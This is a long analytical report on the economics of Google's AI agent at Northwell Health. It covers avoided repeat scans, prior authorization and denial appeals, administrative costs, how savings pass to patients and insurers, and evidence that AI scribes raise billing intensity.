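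The best time to tell doctors about an earlier scan is when they order a new one. At one Ontario hospital described in *Measuring the Benefits of a Regional Imaging Environment*, a technologist checks for outside scans after an emergency room doctor orders a scan. If an outside scan overlaps with the order, the technologist tells the doctor, who decides whether it is sufficient. *Standard Anatomic Terminologies* describes how software could give a similar warning. It would tell a doctor ordering a head CT without contrast dye about an identical earlier scan, and also about a head CT with dye or a neck CT, which may show part of the same area. Google has not said whether its agent can give such a warning when a doctor orders a scan. If it can't, its summary will mainly reach doctors who ask for it, and they may be the ones who already look up old scans.

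### An estimate for 100,000 emergency scans

Nobody has published how many repeat scans Northwell could avoid, but a calculation with invented numbers shows what that depends on. Suppose its emergency departments perform 100,000 CT scans, and 8% of them, or 8,000, follow a comparable scan elsewhere. If Northwell can fetch the earlier record for 70% of those, that leaves 5,600 scans. If 30% of these are avoidable and doctors skip half of the avoidable ones, Northwell avoids 840 scans, worth $420,000 at $500 each.

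In *Patient crossover and potentially avoidable repeat computed tomography exams*, Slovis, Lowry and colleagues (2016) examined 717,231 CTs in a New York City health information exchange between 2009 and 2012. They found that 24,978 of them, or 3.5%, repeated a type of CT the patient had already had at a different site. Half of these repeats came more than 232 days after the earlier scan. Only 5,000, or 0.7% of all the CTs, came within 30 days.

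Neither percentage is exactly what Northwell needs. Slovis and colleagues missed scans outside the exchange and similar scans with a different code, so the true share of comparable scans should be higher. But the 3.5% seems to include the first scan of each set, which is not a repeat, and a three-year-old CT will rarely spare a patient a new one. Any such count also depends heavily on the time limit. *Impact of picture archiving communication systems on rates of duplicate imaging* (You, Yun and Tu, 2008) found that in southwestern Ontario, duplicates made up 2.7% of X-rays and CTs with a one-week limit and 9.8% with a 60-day limit.

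The best available figure for the share of records that Northwell can fetch is 67%, from the Medicare study of repeat imaging, in which 1,998 of 2,980 pairs of separate organizations shared a network. *Airway, breathing, computed tomographic scanning* (2013) is a rough guide to the share of repeats that are avoidable. At one trauma center, 37% of duplicate CTs happened because the disc from the first hospital lacked detailed enough images. The figure of 56% for doctors acting on the information comes from El Paso.

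| Step | Invented value | Closest measured value |
|---|---|---|
| CTs that follow a comparable outside scan | 8% | 3.5% (0.7% within 30 days) |
| Records that Northwell can fetch | 70% | 67% |
| Repeats that are avoidable | 30% | 37% |
| Cases in which doctors act | 50% | 56% |
| Scans avoided per 100,000 | 840 | About 490 (about 100 within 30 days) |

Even these lower totals are probably optimistic. The 37% figure is about missing pictures, which a text summary would not supply. Avoiding 37% of repeats in 56% of cases would also prevent about 21% of all repeats, which seems to be more than returning to the same hospital prevents. In the study by Adler-Milstein and colleagues, doctors repeated scans 13.6% less often for patients who returned to the same organization than for those who went to a connected one. Doctors in the same organization normally have the earlier pictures as well as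 the report, and they know the colleagues who wrote it, so matching that reduction would be a good result for an agent. At 13.6%, Northwell would avoid about 320 scans, or about 64 if only scans from the past 30 days count.

The price of a repeat scan is also uncertain. The totals that Jones and colleagues reported work out to about $249 per preventable repeat at Medicare's 2010 rates and about $970 at the hospital's charges. At $249 each, avoiding 490 scans would be worth about $120,000, and avoiding 100 would be worth about $25,000.

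The first assumption, the share of CTs that follow a comparable outside scan, affects the estimated number of scans most because it is the least certain. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 8%, and because the steps are multiplied together, the estimate would vary by the same factor of more than eleven. How often doctors act has the second-largest effect. If they acted in only 12% of cases, about the rate at which anyone opened the Rochester exchange, the estimate would fall from 490 to around 100. Fetching every record instead of 67% would raise it by only half.

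Northwell could estimate how often patients have a comparable earlier scan elsewhere before it pays for anything. It could take a few hundred recent emergency CTs, search for earlier scans elsewhere and have radiologists judge which were comparable. The sample would need to include patients of different ages and from different hospitals, since a Manhattan hospital with many competitors nearby will see more patients with outside scans than one in a small town.

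A national estimate also suggests that the saving would be small. Lammers and colleagues estimated that nationwide record exchange would save $19 million a year on repeat emergency imaging, Social Work Today (2014) reported. If Northwell performed 1% of the country's emergency scans, its share would be $190,000 a year at the prices of the time. The national estimate is based on one of the largest effects any of these studies found.

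### Omitting a scan the patient needed

Skipping a scan is a saving only if the patient didn't need it. The woman's CT from last month might have shown a normal appendix, but that is almost no evidence that it is normal today. A doctor under pressure to avoid repeats could read "CT abdomen: normal" in a summary and send her home with appendicitis.

The earlier report could also be wrong. If the other hospital's radiologist overlooked an abscess, an accurate summary repeats the mistake, and its citation leads back to the same sentence in the report. Only someone who looks at the images can catch the error. In West Virginia, one recorded reason for repeating scans was that the trauma staff disagreed with the outside report.

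Repeat scans sometimes change treatment. In *Airway, breathing, computed tomographic scanning*, 16 of the 38 patients with a duplicate CT had a change in their management. In Queensland, the repeat scan led to a change for 11 of 60 patients. Better copies of the old images might have led to the same decision for some of them, but a hospital that simply told its doctors to order fewer repeats would probably harm a few patients.

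Vernon and colleagues found no missed injuries among the Wichita patients whose doctors relied on the outside scans, which is somewhat reassuring. But there were only about 85 such patients, so the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. The finding is also limited to doctors who had the images and not just a report.

Even a low rate of missed diagnoses could cancel the financial benefit. Suppose an avoided scan saves $500 and a missed diagnosis leads to $50,000 of extra treatment. One missed diagnosis per 100 avoided scans would wipe out the saving. With 840 avoided scans, that would be about eight patients, whose suffering is not included in this calculation.

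Besides saving money, avoiding a repeat scan reduces a patient's exposure to radiation. Duplicate scans in the *Airway* study gave patients a median of 10.2 millisieverts, about three years of natural background exposure. For an adult, the added cancer risk from one scan is very small. It matters more for children and for patients like the one D'Angelo imagined, with four earlier CTs. The woman with abdominal pain would also avoid the contrast dye, which is an advantage if her kidneys have not recovered.

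### When fuller records lead to more tests

D'Angelo told Gioino that fragmented information has led to "overutilization", meaning too much care. Connecting the records could also increase testing. *Impact of Electronic Information Exchange on Repeat Imaging During 30-Day Readmissions* cites a 2012 study in which doctors with access to earlier imaging results had 40% to 70% greater odds of ordering imaging. The access may not have caused the difference, because those doctors may have differed in other ways, such as by treating patients who needed more scans.

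Finding an earlier report could also lead to another scan. Last month's report might mention a small spot on a woman's lung and recommend another CT in three months. A doctor who would otherwise have missed the report will probably order that scan after reading about it in a summary. The scan may find a cancer early, or the money may be spent on checking a harmless scar. Google's agent points out unfinished tests, so it should help doctors find such recommendations more often. In El Paso, both reviewers agreed for 65% of patients that the outside record would lead them to investigate an earlier diagnosis further.

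Northwell therefore needs to count added scans and missed illnesses as well as canceled orders. The Ontario hospital's two-week trials counted the patients who avoided a scan because of outside images, but not the scans those images prompted. In a fairer test, Northwell would randomly choose which patients' doctors receive the summary. It would then compare the total number of CTs in each group over the next three months, and how many patients in each returned within a week with an illness that a scan would have shown.

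## Preparing prior authorizations and contesting denials

An emergency department can scan the woman with abdominal pain without asking her insurer first, but her Northwell family doctor usually has to ask. Suppose the doctor suspects Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and orders an outpatient MRI of her small intestine, which her insurer covers only if an earlier CT or ultrasound has failed to explain the pain. The CT from the hospital near her relatives meets that condition, but the report never reached her family doctor.

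### From the order to the insurer's decision

Staff at the practice first check that her insurance is active, what it covers and whether the MRI needs approval. CAQH, an industry group that tracks health care paperwork, found in its 2025 index that 96% of coverage checks were fully electronic. Finding out whether a service needs approval is harder. Henry reports in *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* that 62% of physicians have difficulty doing this for medical services.

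Someone then gathers the evidence, such as notes, test results and a list of treatments the patient has tried. Scattered records cause the most trouble at this step. If the patient had an earlier CT elsewhere, a clerk who sees only the Northwell chart won't find it and may send the request without it. Or the doctor may order an avoidable repeat scan just to satisfy the insurer.

The practice submits the request by electronic link, fax or phone, or through the insurer's website. In CAQH's index, 40% of prior authorizations were fully electronic, up from 31% two years earlier. Only 24% of attachments, the supporting documents, were fully electronic, down from 32% a year earlier, after a cyberattack on the claims processor Change Healthcare forced many organizations back to manual work. Physicians told the American Medical Association that they still use the phone more than any other method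 to request authorization for medical services. An agent could therefore find the CT report in seconds, but a clerk might still have to fax it.

Software or a reviewer at the insurer compares the request with the criteria. The insurer can approve all or part of it, deny it or ask for more information. It may also ask the doctor to discuss the case by phone with one of its clinicians.

### From a denial to a ruling

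If the insurer denies the MRI, Northwell's staff have to work out why. If the insurer was missing a CT report, that's easy to fix once someone finds the report. If the insurer has the report but considers the MRI unnecessary, the doctor needs to make a medical argument for it. If the plan excludes the service altogether, more records won't help.

The appeal addresses the insurer's stated reason for the denial, cites the insurer's criteria and includes the evidence. A reviewer at the insurer then rules on it. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial. This doesn't happen automatically in Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, or in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans.

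D'Angelo did not tell Gioino whether the 400 Northwell employees contest refused authorizations or claims denied after care, but they probably contest both. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* treats the two separately.

Google's product drafts prior authorization requests and appeals, and it has ready-made skills for reviewing medical necessity and determining benefits, according to Pennic.

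| Step | Reported task for Google's agent | A failure it could not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Check coverage | Checks the plan and estimates what the patient will owe | The practice has an old insurance card |
| Gather evidence | Finds records and prepares the request | The CT report never reached Northwell |
| Submit the request | None specified | The insurer wants a fax |
| Decide | Helps the insurer's reviewer compare the request with its policy | The doctor disagrees with the policy |
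| Read the denial | None specified | The insurer gives a vague reason |
| Appeal | Drafts the appeal | The plan excludes the service |

Kurian writes that the product can take work "through to completion with human oversight", which might include submitting a request. Even if it can't change a patient's chart, it might still be able to send a form to an insurer. The errors found in AI summaries matter more here, because an invented statement in a request is a false statement to an insurer under a doctor's name. Someone at Northwell should check every cited fact before the request is sent.

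### The 400 employees and the 90%

The 400 employees fight insurance denials, and D'Angelo told Gioino that "we overturn over 90% of them". He didn't specify the period or the insurers, and he didn't define "overturn", so it isn't clear whether a partial reversal counts.

The figure most likely means that Northwell wins more than 90% of the cases it contests. Suppose insurers issue 1,000 denials, and Northwell contests the 300 it thinks it can win and wins 270. Its success rate is 90%, but 730 of the denials stand. To reverse 90% of all denials, Northwell would have to win 900 cases.

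KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers nationwide fully or partly denied 7.7% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. Out of every 1,000 requests, insurers denied 77, received appeals on about 9 and reversed about 7, so only about 9% of all denials ended in a reversal.

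The rates differ a good deal by type of insurance. The 2025 figures below, for standard requests to the largest insurers, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

| Insurance | Year | Requests denied | Appeals that reversed a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 2024 | 7.7% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage | 2025 | 12% | 67% |
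| Medicaid managed care | 2025 | 14% | 47% |
| ACA marketplaces using HealthCare.gov | 2025 | 18% | 43% |
| Traditional Medicare | 2022 | 27.6% | 28.7% |

The two rows for Medicare Advantage don't prove that insurers became stricter in 2025, because KFF weighted the newer figures by enrollment. That gives more influence to UnitedHealth, which gets few requests per member and denies a large share of them.

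Northwell's 90% is higher than any of these averages but believable. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials and Kaiser only 51%, so a hospital's success depends partly on which insurers its patients have. A department of 400 specialists should also do better than a small practice. In the AMA's 2024 survey, only about one in five physicians always appealed an adverse decision. As reasons for not appealing, 67% cited past experience suggesting that an appeal wouldn't work, and 55% cited a lack of staff or time.

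A high reversal rate could mean that insurers deny care they should approve, but KFF points out that it could equally mean the first request lacked a document. KFF also notes that a reversal by an independent reviewer counts against a Medicare Advantage plan's quality rating, so these insurers may reverse some denials themselves before the cases reach that stage.

In assessing Google's product, the reasons insurers reverse denials matter more than how often they do. Northwell could sort 300 reversed denials by why the insurer reversed them. If the deciding document was already in Northwell's chart, an agent could have attached it to the first request and prevented the denial. If the document came from another hospital, the exchange networks would have had to retrieve it first. If Northwell won without new evidence, scattered records were not the problem. Northwell does not appear to have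 published such a breakdown.

### What the work costs

If each of the 400 employees costs Northwell $90,000 a year in pay and benefits, the department costs $36 million a year. If the agent let Northwell do the same work with 30% fewer people, Northwell would save $10.8 million a year before paying Google. The $90,000 and the 30% are assumptions.

The saving would be about 0.05% of Northwell's 2025 revenue of $20 billion, and about 4% of its operating income of $248 million. The department covers its own wages if it recovers payments worth at least 0.18% of revenue that insurers would otherwise have kept. Northwell might therefore prefer to keep all 400 people and have them contest more denials, which would bring in extra income while leaving labor costs unchanged.

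Authorization requests may take far more work than appeals. Gioino cites about 40 requests and 13 hours of work a week for each physician, figures from the AMA's 2025 survey of 1,000 practicing physicians. If 5,000 of Northwell's 20,000 physicians had that workload, requests would take 65,000 hours a week, or about 1,600 full-time jobs.

That is probably the wrong way to scale the survey, though, because the AMA accepted only physicians who complete prior authorizations in a typical week. This excluded, for example, any radiologist or emergency physician who never fills one in. The AMA drew its 2024 sample from an online panel run by Medscape, a medical website, and the answers are estimates from memory.

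The survey's workload figures have at least been steady. O'Reilly's *Survey quantifies time burdens of prior authorization* describes an early edition that found 37 requests a week, and Healio's *AMA* (2024) reported 43 requests and 12 hours. The survey is less reliable on denials. In the 2025 edition, 32% of physicians said insurers often or always deny their requests, while insurers' own figures put the average denial rate between 8% and 18%.

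The American Hospital Association's estimate is much harder to trace. *Making Health Care More Affordable* (2026), the association's seven-page policy paper, states in one sentence that administrative staff and technology account for 25% to 35% of all health spending, but it cites no study and shows no calculation. The estimate includes electronic records, cybersecurity, quality reporting and data analysis as well as billing and prior authorization. The association represents hospitals, and the paper proposes lighter regulation and more standardized insurance rules as remedies.

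Other estimates fall in a similar range when they use a similarly broad definition:

- Himmelstein, Campbell and Woolhandler put administration at about 34% of spending in 2017, or more than $800 billion, according to a Reuters report quoted by Capitol Fax (2020).
- Center for American Progress cites an estimate of 31% for 1999. It also cites another paper by Woolhandler and Himmelstein that put the 2017 total at $1.1 trillion, so even overlapping authors disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars about the same year.
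- Econofact gives a range of 15% to 30%.

Himmelstein and Woolhandler are longtime advocates of a single public insurer, which would eliminate much of this work. Better figures may not be available soon, because a study described by Penn LDI found a lack of accurate public data on hospitals' administrative costs.

Narrower counts give much smaller totals. CAQH estimates that the medical industry spent $75.3 billion on routine transactions such as coverage checks, authorizations and claims. The hospital association estimates that its members spent $43 billion in 2025 seeking payment for care they had already given (Southwick, 2026, *Hospitals spent $43 billion to get payments from insurers*). National health spending probably reached $5.7 trillion that year, according to a federal projection cited by ASHE, a society of hospital engineers. CAQH's total is about 1.3% of that, and the hospitals'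 $43 billion is about 0.8%. These shares are a closer guide than the 25% to 35% range to the costs an agent like Google's could reduce.

### Why insurers require approval

Insurers argue that some care doctors order is unnecessary and that checking beforehand is one of the few ways to avoid paying for it. The best evidence for this comes from drugs. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg et al., 2023) used Medicare's random assignment of many low-income people to drug plans to study the effect of requiring approval. When a plan required approval for a drug, its members used about 27% less of it. The restrictions saved about $96 per person a year in drug spending and added about $10 in paperwork costs. But roughly half of the people who went without the drug took no substitute, and the savings don't show whether they needed one.

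KFF reports that traditional Medicare saved about $650 million over four years after it began requiring prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. Fraud and overuse are unusually common in that service, so the result is weak evidence that requiring prior authorization for MRIs would save money.

Most requests also go through quickly. The median decision on a standard request took about a day in 2025. According to California Insider, a spokesman for CVS Health, which owns Aetna, said the company approves more than 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours. However, the median doesn't show how long the slowest decisions took.

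The evidence of harm comes mainly from doctors. In the AMA's 2025 survey, 95% said prior authorization delays necessary care, 79% said patients abandon treatment because of it, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospitalization or death. The survey doesn't measure how often these events occur per request. A physician who files 40 requests a week makes about 2,000 a year, so one event in a career could be a tiny fraction of requests. Nobody checked the reported cases against charts, but serious harm reported by a quarter of doctors is hard to dismiss.

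The survey also found that 88% of physicians think prior authorization increases the overall use of care by leading to failed cheaper treatments and extra visits. The drug study, by contrast, suggests that prior authorization lowers drug spending, but those savings may not carry over to hospital care.

### AI on both sides

More than half of health plans and a quarter of providers now use AI, according to CAQH's 2025 index. Providers are catching up, and AJMC (2026) reports that their use of AI has grown by almost 40% on average since 2024, much of it in administrative work such as prior authorization.

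Google Cloud sells its agent to both sides and publishes a technical design for insurers that want to automate how they process authorization requests. It also supplies AI to Waystar, a billing company that works for hospitals. According to MedCity News (2026), Waystar says its software has prevented more than $15 billion in denied claims since 2024 and cut the time spent on appeals by about 90%. These are the vendor's own figures, with no published method. If they held at Northwell, the 30% estimate in the example above would be far too conservative.

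If appeals cost less to prepare, providers would probably file more of them. The number could grow considerably, since 88.5% of Medicare Advantage denials went unchallenged in 2024. An insurer that receives three times as many appeals has to hire reviewers, automate the reviews or make its first decisions more carefully. More careful first decisions would be good for everyone, but an insurer could also ask for more documents with each request, since an AI agent can supply them at almost no cost. Both sides would then process more paperwork for the same care. Six in ten physicians in the AMA survey were concerned that AI could increase denial rates. Patients are also using AI to appeal denials, as Semuels (2026) describes in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*.

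Highmark Health is a better place than Northwell to find out which way this goes, because it owns both an insurer and hospitals and could count the hours each spends on a request. But owning both had not solved the problem a few years ago, when Highmark's clinicians told it to keep working on prior authorization, although some of their complaints must have been about other companies' plans. Kaiser, which has its own hospitals and an affiliated medical group, has fewer requests to handle. Its Medicare Advantage plans handled 0.6 per member in 2024, compared with an average of 1.7. Kaiser seems to have achieved this without needing AI, by requiring approval less often.

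About 60 insurers pledged in June 2025 to reduce and simplify prior authorization, and by April 2026 the largest said they had cut 11% of their requirements, Healthcare Dive reported. Only a third of the physicians in the AMA survey expected the pledge to make a meaningful difference.

### Federal and New York rules

In 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) finalized a rule that requires many insurers to decide urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days (CMS, 2024). Insurers must also give a specific reason for each denial. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* notes that CMS declined to define "specific reason" but suggested that citing the relevant plan provision could be enough. These requirements began to take effect in 2026.

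From January 1, 2027, the same insurers must offer an electronic link, based on the FHIR standard, for hospital software to send requests. According to CMS, the link must return an approval, a denial with its reason, or a request for more information. This would remove much of the faxing and give an agent a denial reason it could act on immediately. Some of the time saved may also be due to the link rather than Google. CAQH (2026) estimates that an older electronic standard already saves providers 15 minutes per request compared with fax, email or mail, which is most of the roughly 20 minutes that the AMA's figures imply. But in CAQH's 2025 survey, 63% of medical plans were still building the link and only 20% of providers had started work on their side.

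The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and plans sold on the federal ACA marketplace. It does not cover plans sold on New York's state-run marketplace, employer plans or, for now, drugs. Many of Northwell's patients will therefore see no direct benefit in January.

New York law requires a clinical peer reviewer, such as a physician, to make any denial based on medical necessity, and generally gives insurers three business days to decide once they have the necessary information. Patients can then take a denial to an outside reviewer whose decision binds the insurer. The law applies whether or not software helped with the review, but it doesn't cover employers that pay for their workers' care directly, as many large companies do. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules, which also require a qualified clinician to review such denials.

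A human signature is a weak safeguard if the person signing barely reviews the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Only 24% of physicians in the AMA's 2025 survey said that qualified clinicians consistently review denials for medical necessity. Since January 2025, California law has forbidden insurers to base such a denial on AI alone, but this protection still depends on a clinician taking the time to read the case.

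## Counting the savings and who receives them

When a Northwell emergency doctor reads a patient's CT report from last month and decides she doesn't need another scan for her abdominal pain, her insurer saves money and Northwell usually loses some. The amounts depend on how the insurer pays Northwell.

### A ledger for one avoided scan

Suppose Northwell charges $500 for the scan and spends $100 on dye, supplies and extra staff time. Northwell avoids that $100, the scan's variable cost, if it doesn't scan the woman. The scanner and the building cost the same either way. Under fee-for-service, she pays 20% of the price (her coinsurance) and her insurer pays the rest.

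Without the scan, she saves $100 and her insurer saves $400. Northwell loses that $500 in revenue but saves $100 in costs, so it is $400 worse off. The $500 is a transfer, so society's net gain is $100, the value of the dye, supplies and time that Northwell can now use for someone else.

Northwell's result changes completely if the insurer pays it a fixed sum for all of the woman's care. In the table, she owes no coinsurance under a fixed payment. Under shared savings, the insurer gives Northwell half of its own savings.

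| Who gains or loses | Fee-for-service | Shared savings | Fixed payment, scan at Northwell | Fixed payment, scan at another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | +$100 | +$100 | $0 | $0 |
| Insurer | +$400 | +$200 | $0 | $0 |
| Northwell | −$400 | −$200 | +$100 | +$500 |
| Other hospital | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$400 |
| Society | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |

The last column assumes a contract under which Northwell pays for the woman's care wherever she gets it. Avoiding a $500 scan at another hospital is then worth five times as much to Northwell as avoiding one of its own. A system with many such contracts would have good reason to make its scans easy for other hospitals to find, but Google's agent does not do this.

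The patient's share of the savings also depends on her insurance. If she has not yet met her deductible, the amount she must pay each year before her plan contributes, she could save the full $500. If she has already reached her plan's annual limit on out-of-pocket costs, she saves nothing. The insurer's share often goes to her employer instead. *Who Pays for Rising Health Care Prices?* (Brot, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of people with employer coverage are in plans where the employer pays for the care and an insurer only runs the plan.

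Northwell might not lose the $400 if its scanners are busy, because another patient could take the open slot. That patient would get a scan sooner, but total spending on scans wouldn't fall.

The estimate based on published figures is 490 avoided scans per 100,000, which would save fee-for-service patients $49,000 and insurers $196,000. Northwell would lose $196,000, not counting the cost of missing any diagnosis that a skipped scan would have caught.

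### Winning appeals and saving labor

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a $10,000 claim for treatment that Northwell has already given. Northwell spends $200 on an appeal, the insurer spends $100 reviewing it, and the insurer then pays the claim. Northwell is $9,800 better off than if it had accepted the denial, and the insurer is $10,100 worse off, so society has lost $300 worth of work.

The payment may be fair and may spare the patient a bill, but D'Angelo's success rate of over 90% reflects money that moved from insurers to Northwell. Insurers get that money from premiums, so an agent that helped Northwell win more appeals would tend to raise premiums slightly. If the insurer had refused the treatment in advance, a successful appeal would lead to more care and more spending, and the appeal's value would depend on how much the care helped the patient.

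By contrast, if the agent cuts the labor cost of preparing the same appeal from $200 to $50, society saves $150, because workers can spend that time on other work. In the invented example of 30% fewer denial staff, the $10.8 million a year that Northwell would save would also be a saving to society, more than 200 times the $49,000 gain from avoided scans. Northwell would receive all of it at first.

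Savings in office work are at least plausible. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports a developer's claim that its AI software, which turns medical records into standard billing codes, saved the emergency departments of a five-hospital system more than $1 million a year. The developer sells the software, but the figure is small enough to believe.

If Northwell instead kept all 400 people to contest more denials, it would save no labor, and the people who pay premiums would be worse off.

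### From Northwell's costs to a family's premium

According to the headline of Gioino's article, hospitals like Northwell hope Google's product will bring down "your medical bill". Avoiding a scan directly lowers the bill of a patient who pays coinsurance. Savings on office work reach patients only if Northwell accepts lower prices, insurers lower premiums, and employers let workers keep some of the difference.

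There is good evidence that insurers pass higher health spending on through premiums. Brot and colleagues used hospital mergers to study what happens when prices rise for reasons unrelated to the local economy. Mergers that seemed likely to substantially reduce competition raised prices by 5.9% on average, and premiums rose by almost as much as health spending did. The study looked at price increases, and premiums may fall more slowly than they rise. But federal rules require insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of most premiums on care and quality improvement or refund the difference, so an insurer could not easily keep a large saving for long.

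It is much less clear that a hospital with lower costs will charge less. Hospitals and insurers negotiate prices, and a hospital can ask for more if the insurer would struggle to sell a plan without it. *Beyond Cost Shifting* (2025), a paper from ERIC, a lobby group for large employers, cites a study in which each additional percentage point of a hospital system's market share was associated with $88 to $118 more per admission. *How Do Hospitals Exert Market Power?* found that prices were higher where a few hospitals dominated the market, and that large insurers were less able to hold prices down in the most concentrated markets. Reducing Northwell's paperwork costs would not make insurers any less reliant on including it in their plans.

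Mergers offer a rough test of whether hospitals pass savings on to their customers, because mergers sometimes lower costs. Schmitt (2017), in *Do Hospital Mergers Reduce Costs?*, found that costs at acquired hospitals fell by 4% to 7%. Brot and colleagues found that prices rose after mergers that reduced competition and changed little after the others. The two studies cover different sets of mergers, so this is only suggestive, but hospitals don't seem to have passed on much of the savings.

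Northwell's prices appear to be high. EmblemHealth's *Northwell Contract Negotiations*, a statement the insurer published during contract talks, put them at around 342% of Medicare's and the break-even level at about 119%. 32BJ Health Fund, which funds health care for a building workers' union, testified that private purchasers in New York paid hospitals an average of 310% of Medicare's prices in 2022, compared with 250% nationally. Both organizations want Northwell to charge less. EmblemHealth also said Northwell had insisted on terms that would stop the insurer from steering members to cheaper hospitals, one of the few ways an insurer can put pressure on a large system.

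Prices at nearly three times the break-even level are hard to reconcile with Northwell's 1.2% operating margin. The mismatch may be partly because the break-even figure covers only hospital services, while Northwell's accounts also include doctors' practices, teaching and research. If Northwell gave up its whole 2025 operating income of $248 million, it could cut what it charges patients and insurers by only 1.4%, so a larger cut would have to come from lower costs.

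Northwell has other uses for any savings. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Northwell told investors staffing shortages, inflation and payment pressure were holding back its results, and that its response included "new revenue opportunities" as well as lower expenses. Its spending on salaries and benefits grew by $1 billion in 2025, to $12.6 billion, partly because of the Nuvance merger. The $10.8 million from the denial department would cover about 1% of that increase.

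Price disputes can also leave patients worse off before anyone saves money. *Fidelis patients face coverage issues with Northwell doctors* (Colangelo, 2026) reported in July that members of Fidelis, another insurer, had to find new doctors or pay out-of-network costs because of a contract dispute. *Hospital-insurer negotiation brinkmanship is increasing* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a study of almost 15,000 relationships between hospitals and insurers. Between 2021 and 2025, one side publicly gave notice that it would end the contract in 8% of these relationships, and 28% of those episodes ended with the hospital leaving the network. Profitable hospitals and those with high prices were more likely to be involved.

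### A contract that did lower prices

The best evidence that savings at Northwell can reach patients is a contract it signed with the 32BJ Health Fund in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Northwell and NYC Union Make Deal to Save on Health-Care Costs* (2025) reported that the fund would contract directly with Northwell, reducing the role of traditional insurers. The fund and Northwell Direct, the Northwell subsidiary that sells care to employers and unions, jointly announced that the fund expected to save $46 million, or 20%, in the first year. That is about $270 for each of the 170,000 people covered.

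Members' payments fell as well:

| Member's payment in the Northwell Direct network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | $1,000 | $100 |
| Outpatient hospital visit | $250 | $75 |
| Visit to a Northwell doctor | $40 | $0 |

The partners estimated that members would save about $5 million from these changes. The contract also removes a layer of administration and caps Northwell's fee increases at 5% a year. All of these savings are the partners' own projections, and neither partner has published results. If Northwell raised its fees by 5% every year, a 20% price cut would disappear in less than five years, although the fund would presumably have faced increases under its old contract too.

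This deal came 11 months before Google's launch and had nothing to do with AI, but the contract shows how a purchaser could claim a share of what AI saves. In exchange, the fund restored Northwell to preferred status in its plan. A similar buyer could argue that the agent has cut Northwell's administrative costs, ask for lower fees, and write the reduction into the contract.

Workers might gain more than the amount premiums fall. Brot and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar of hospital revenue from a merger's price increase lowers payroll at other local employers by $1.69, because higher premiums lead them to cut jobs. The estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval of $0.49 to $2.88. If lower prices had the opposite effect, some of the benefit would go to people who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The 32BJ Health Fund made a similar argument about wages in its testimony, estimating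 that its members could have received $5,000 more in pay if health costs had risen only with inflation from 2012 to 2022.

For patients whose insurers have no such contract, who receives the savings depends largely on whether Northwell is paid for each service or a fixed amount per patient. Northwell does not appear to have published what share of its revenue comes from fixed payments. If the share is small, as it is at most large US health systems, Northwell would be paying Google for software that reduces its own revenue from scans.

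### Whether AI makes bills larger

AI can also raise what a hospital charges for the same care, because a note that records more of a patient's problems can justify a more expensive billing code. Most of the evidence is about AI scribes, such as the Abridge software that Northwell uses, and programs that search charts for more diagnoses to bill.

The most careful study comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, using 1.2 million outpatient visits. It measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price each service. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, worth $3,044 per physician a year at Medicare's prices, and insurers denied their claims no more often than before.

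Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so part of the increase in billing was for additional care. The physicians chose when to start using the software, and those who were already becoming busier may have been more eager to try it, although the two groups' billing followed similar trends beforehand. If 5,000 Northwell physicians had the same increase, Northwell would bill about $15 million more a year at Medicare's prices, which is more than the assumed labor saving in the denial department. Private insurers would pay more for the same units.

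Vendors report larger effects. Axios describes a case study in which the AI scribe Suki raised monthly revenue by up to $1,000 per clinician, about four times the San Francisco average. Such gains help sell the software, so hospitals and vendors are unlikely to publicize cases where billing stayed flat.

Insurers see more intensive coding as a major cause of rising costs. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed hospital claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans with about 62 million members. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024. The researchers attributed about a fifth of this increase, nearly 2 percentage points, to hospitals coding more patients as complex without a matching increase in care. At the 10% of hospitals where the share of complex admissions grew fastest, it rose from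 46.8% to 59.8% in about three years, compared with a rise of 4.2 percentage points at the other hospitals.

According to the analysis, in maternity wards at the hospitals where coding of anemia after childbirth grew fastest, the diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of admissions, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited such cases at a hospital system where coding had grown unusually fast and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

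Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used AI. They linked the increase to AI because the two happened at about the same time. They also selected the fastest-growing hospitals after the fact, so the group was certain to show dramatic growth. Those hospitals also started from a lower level than the others. Many women with mild anemia need iron rather than a transfusion, so the flat transfusion rate is weaker evidence than the audit.

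Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* puts the national cost at about $2.3 billion, including $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The total is only 0.04% of US health spending. Highmark and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, two of the launch customers for Google's agent, are members of the association.

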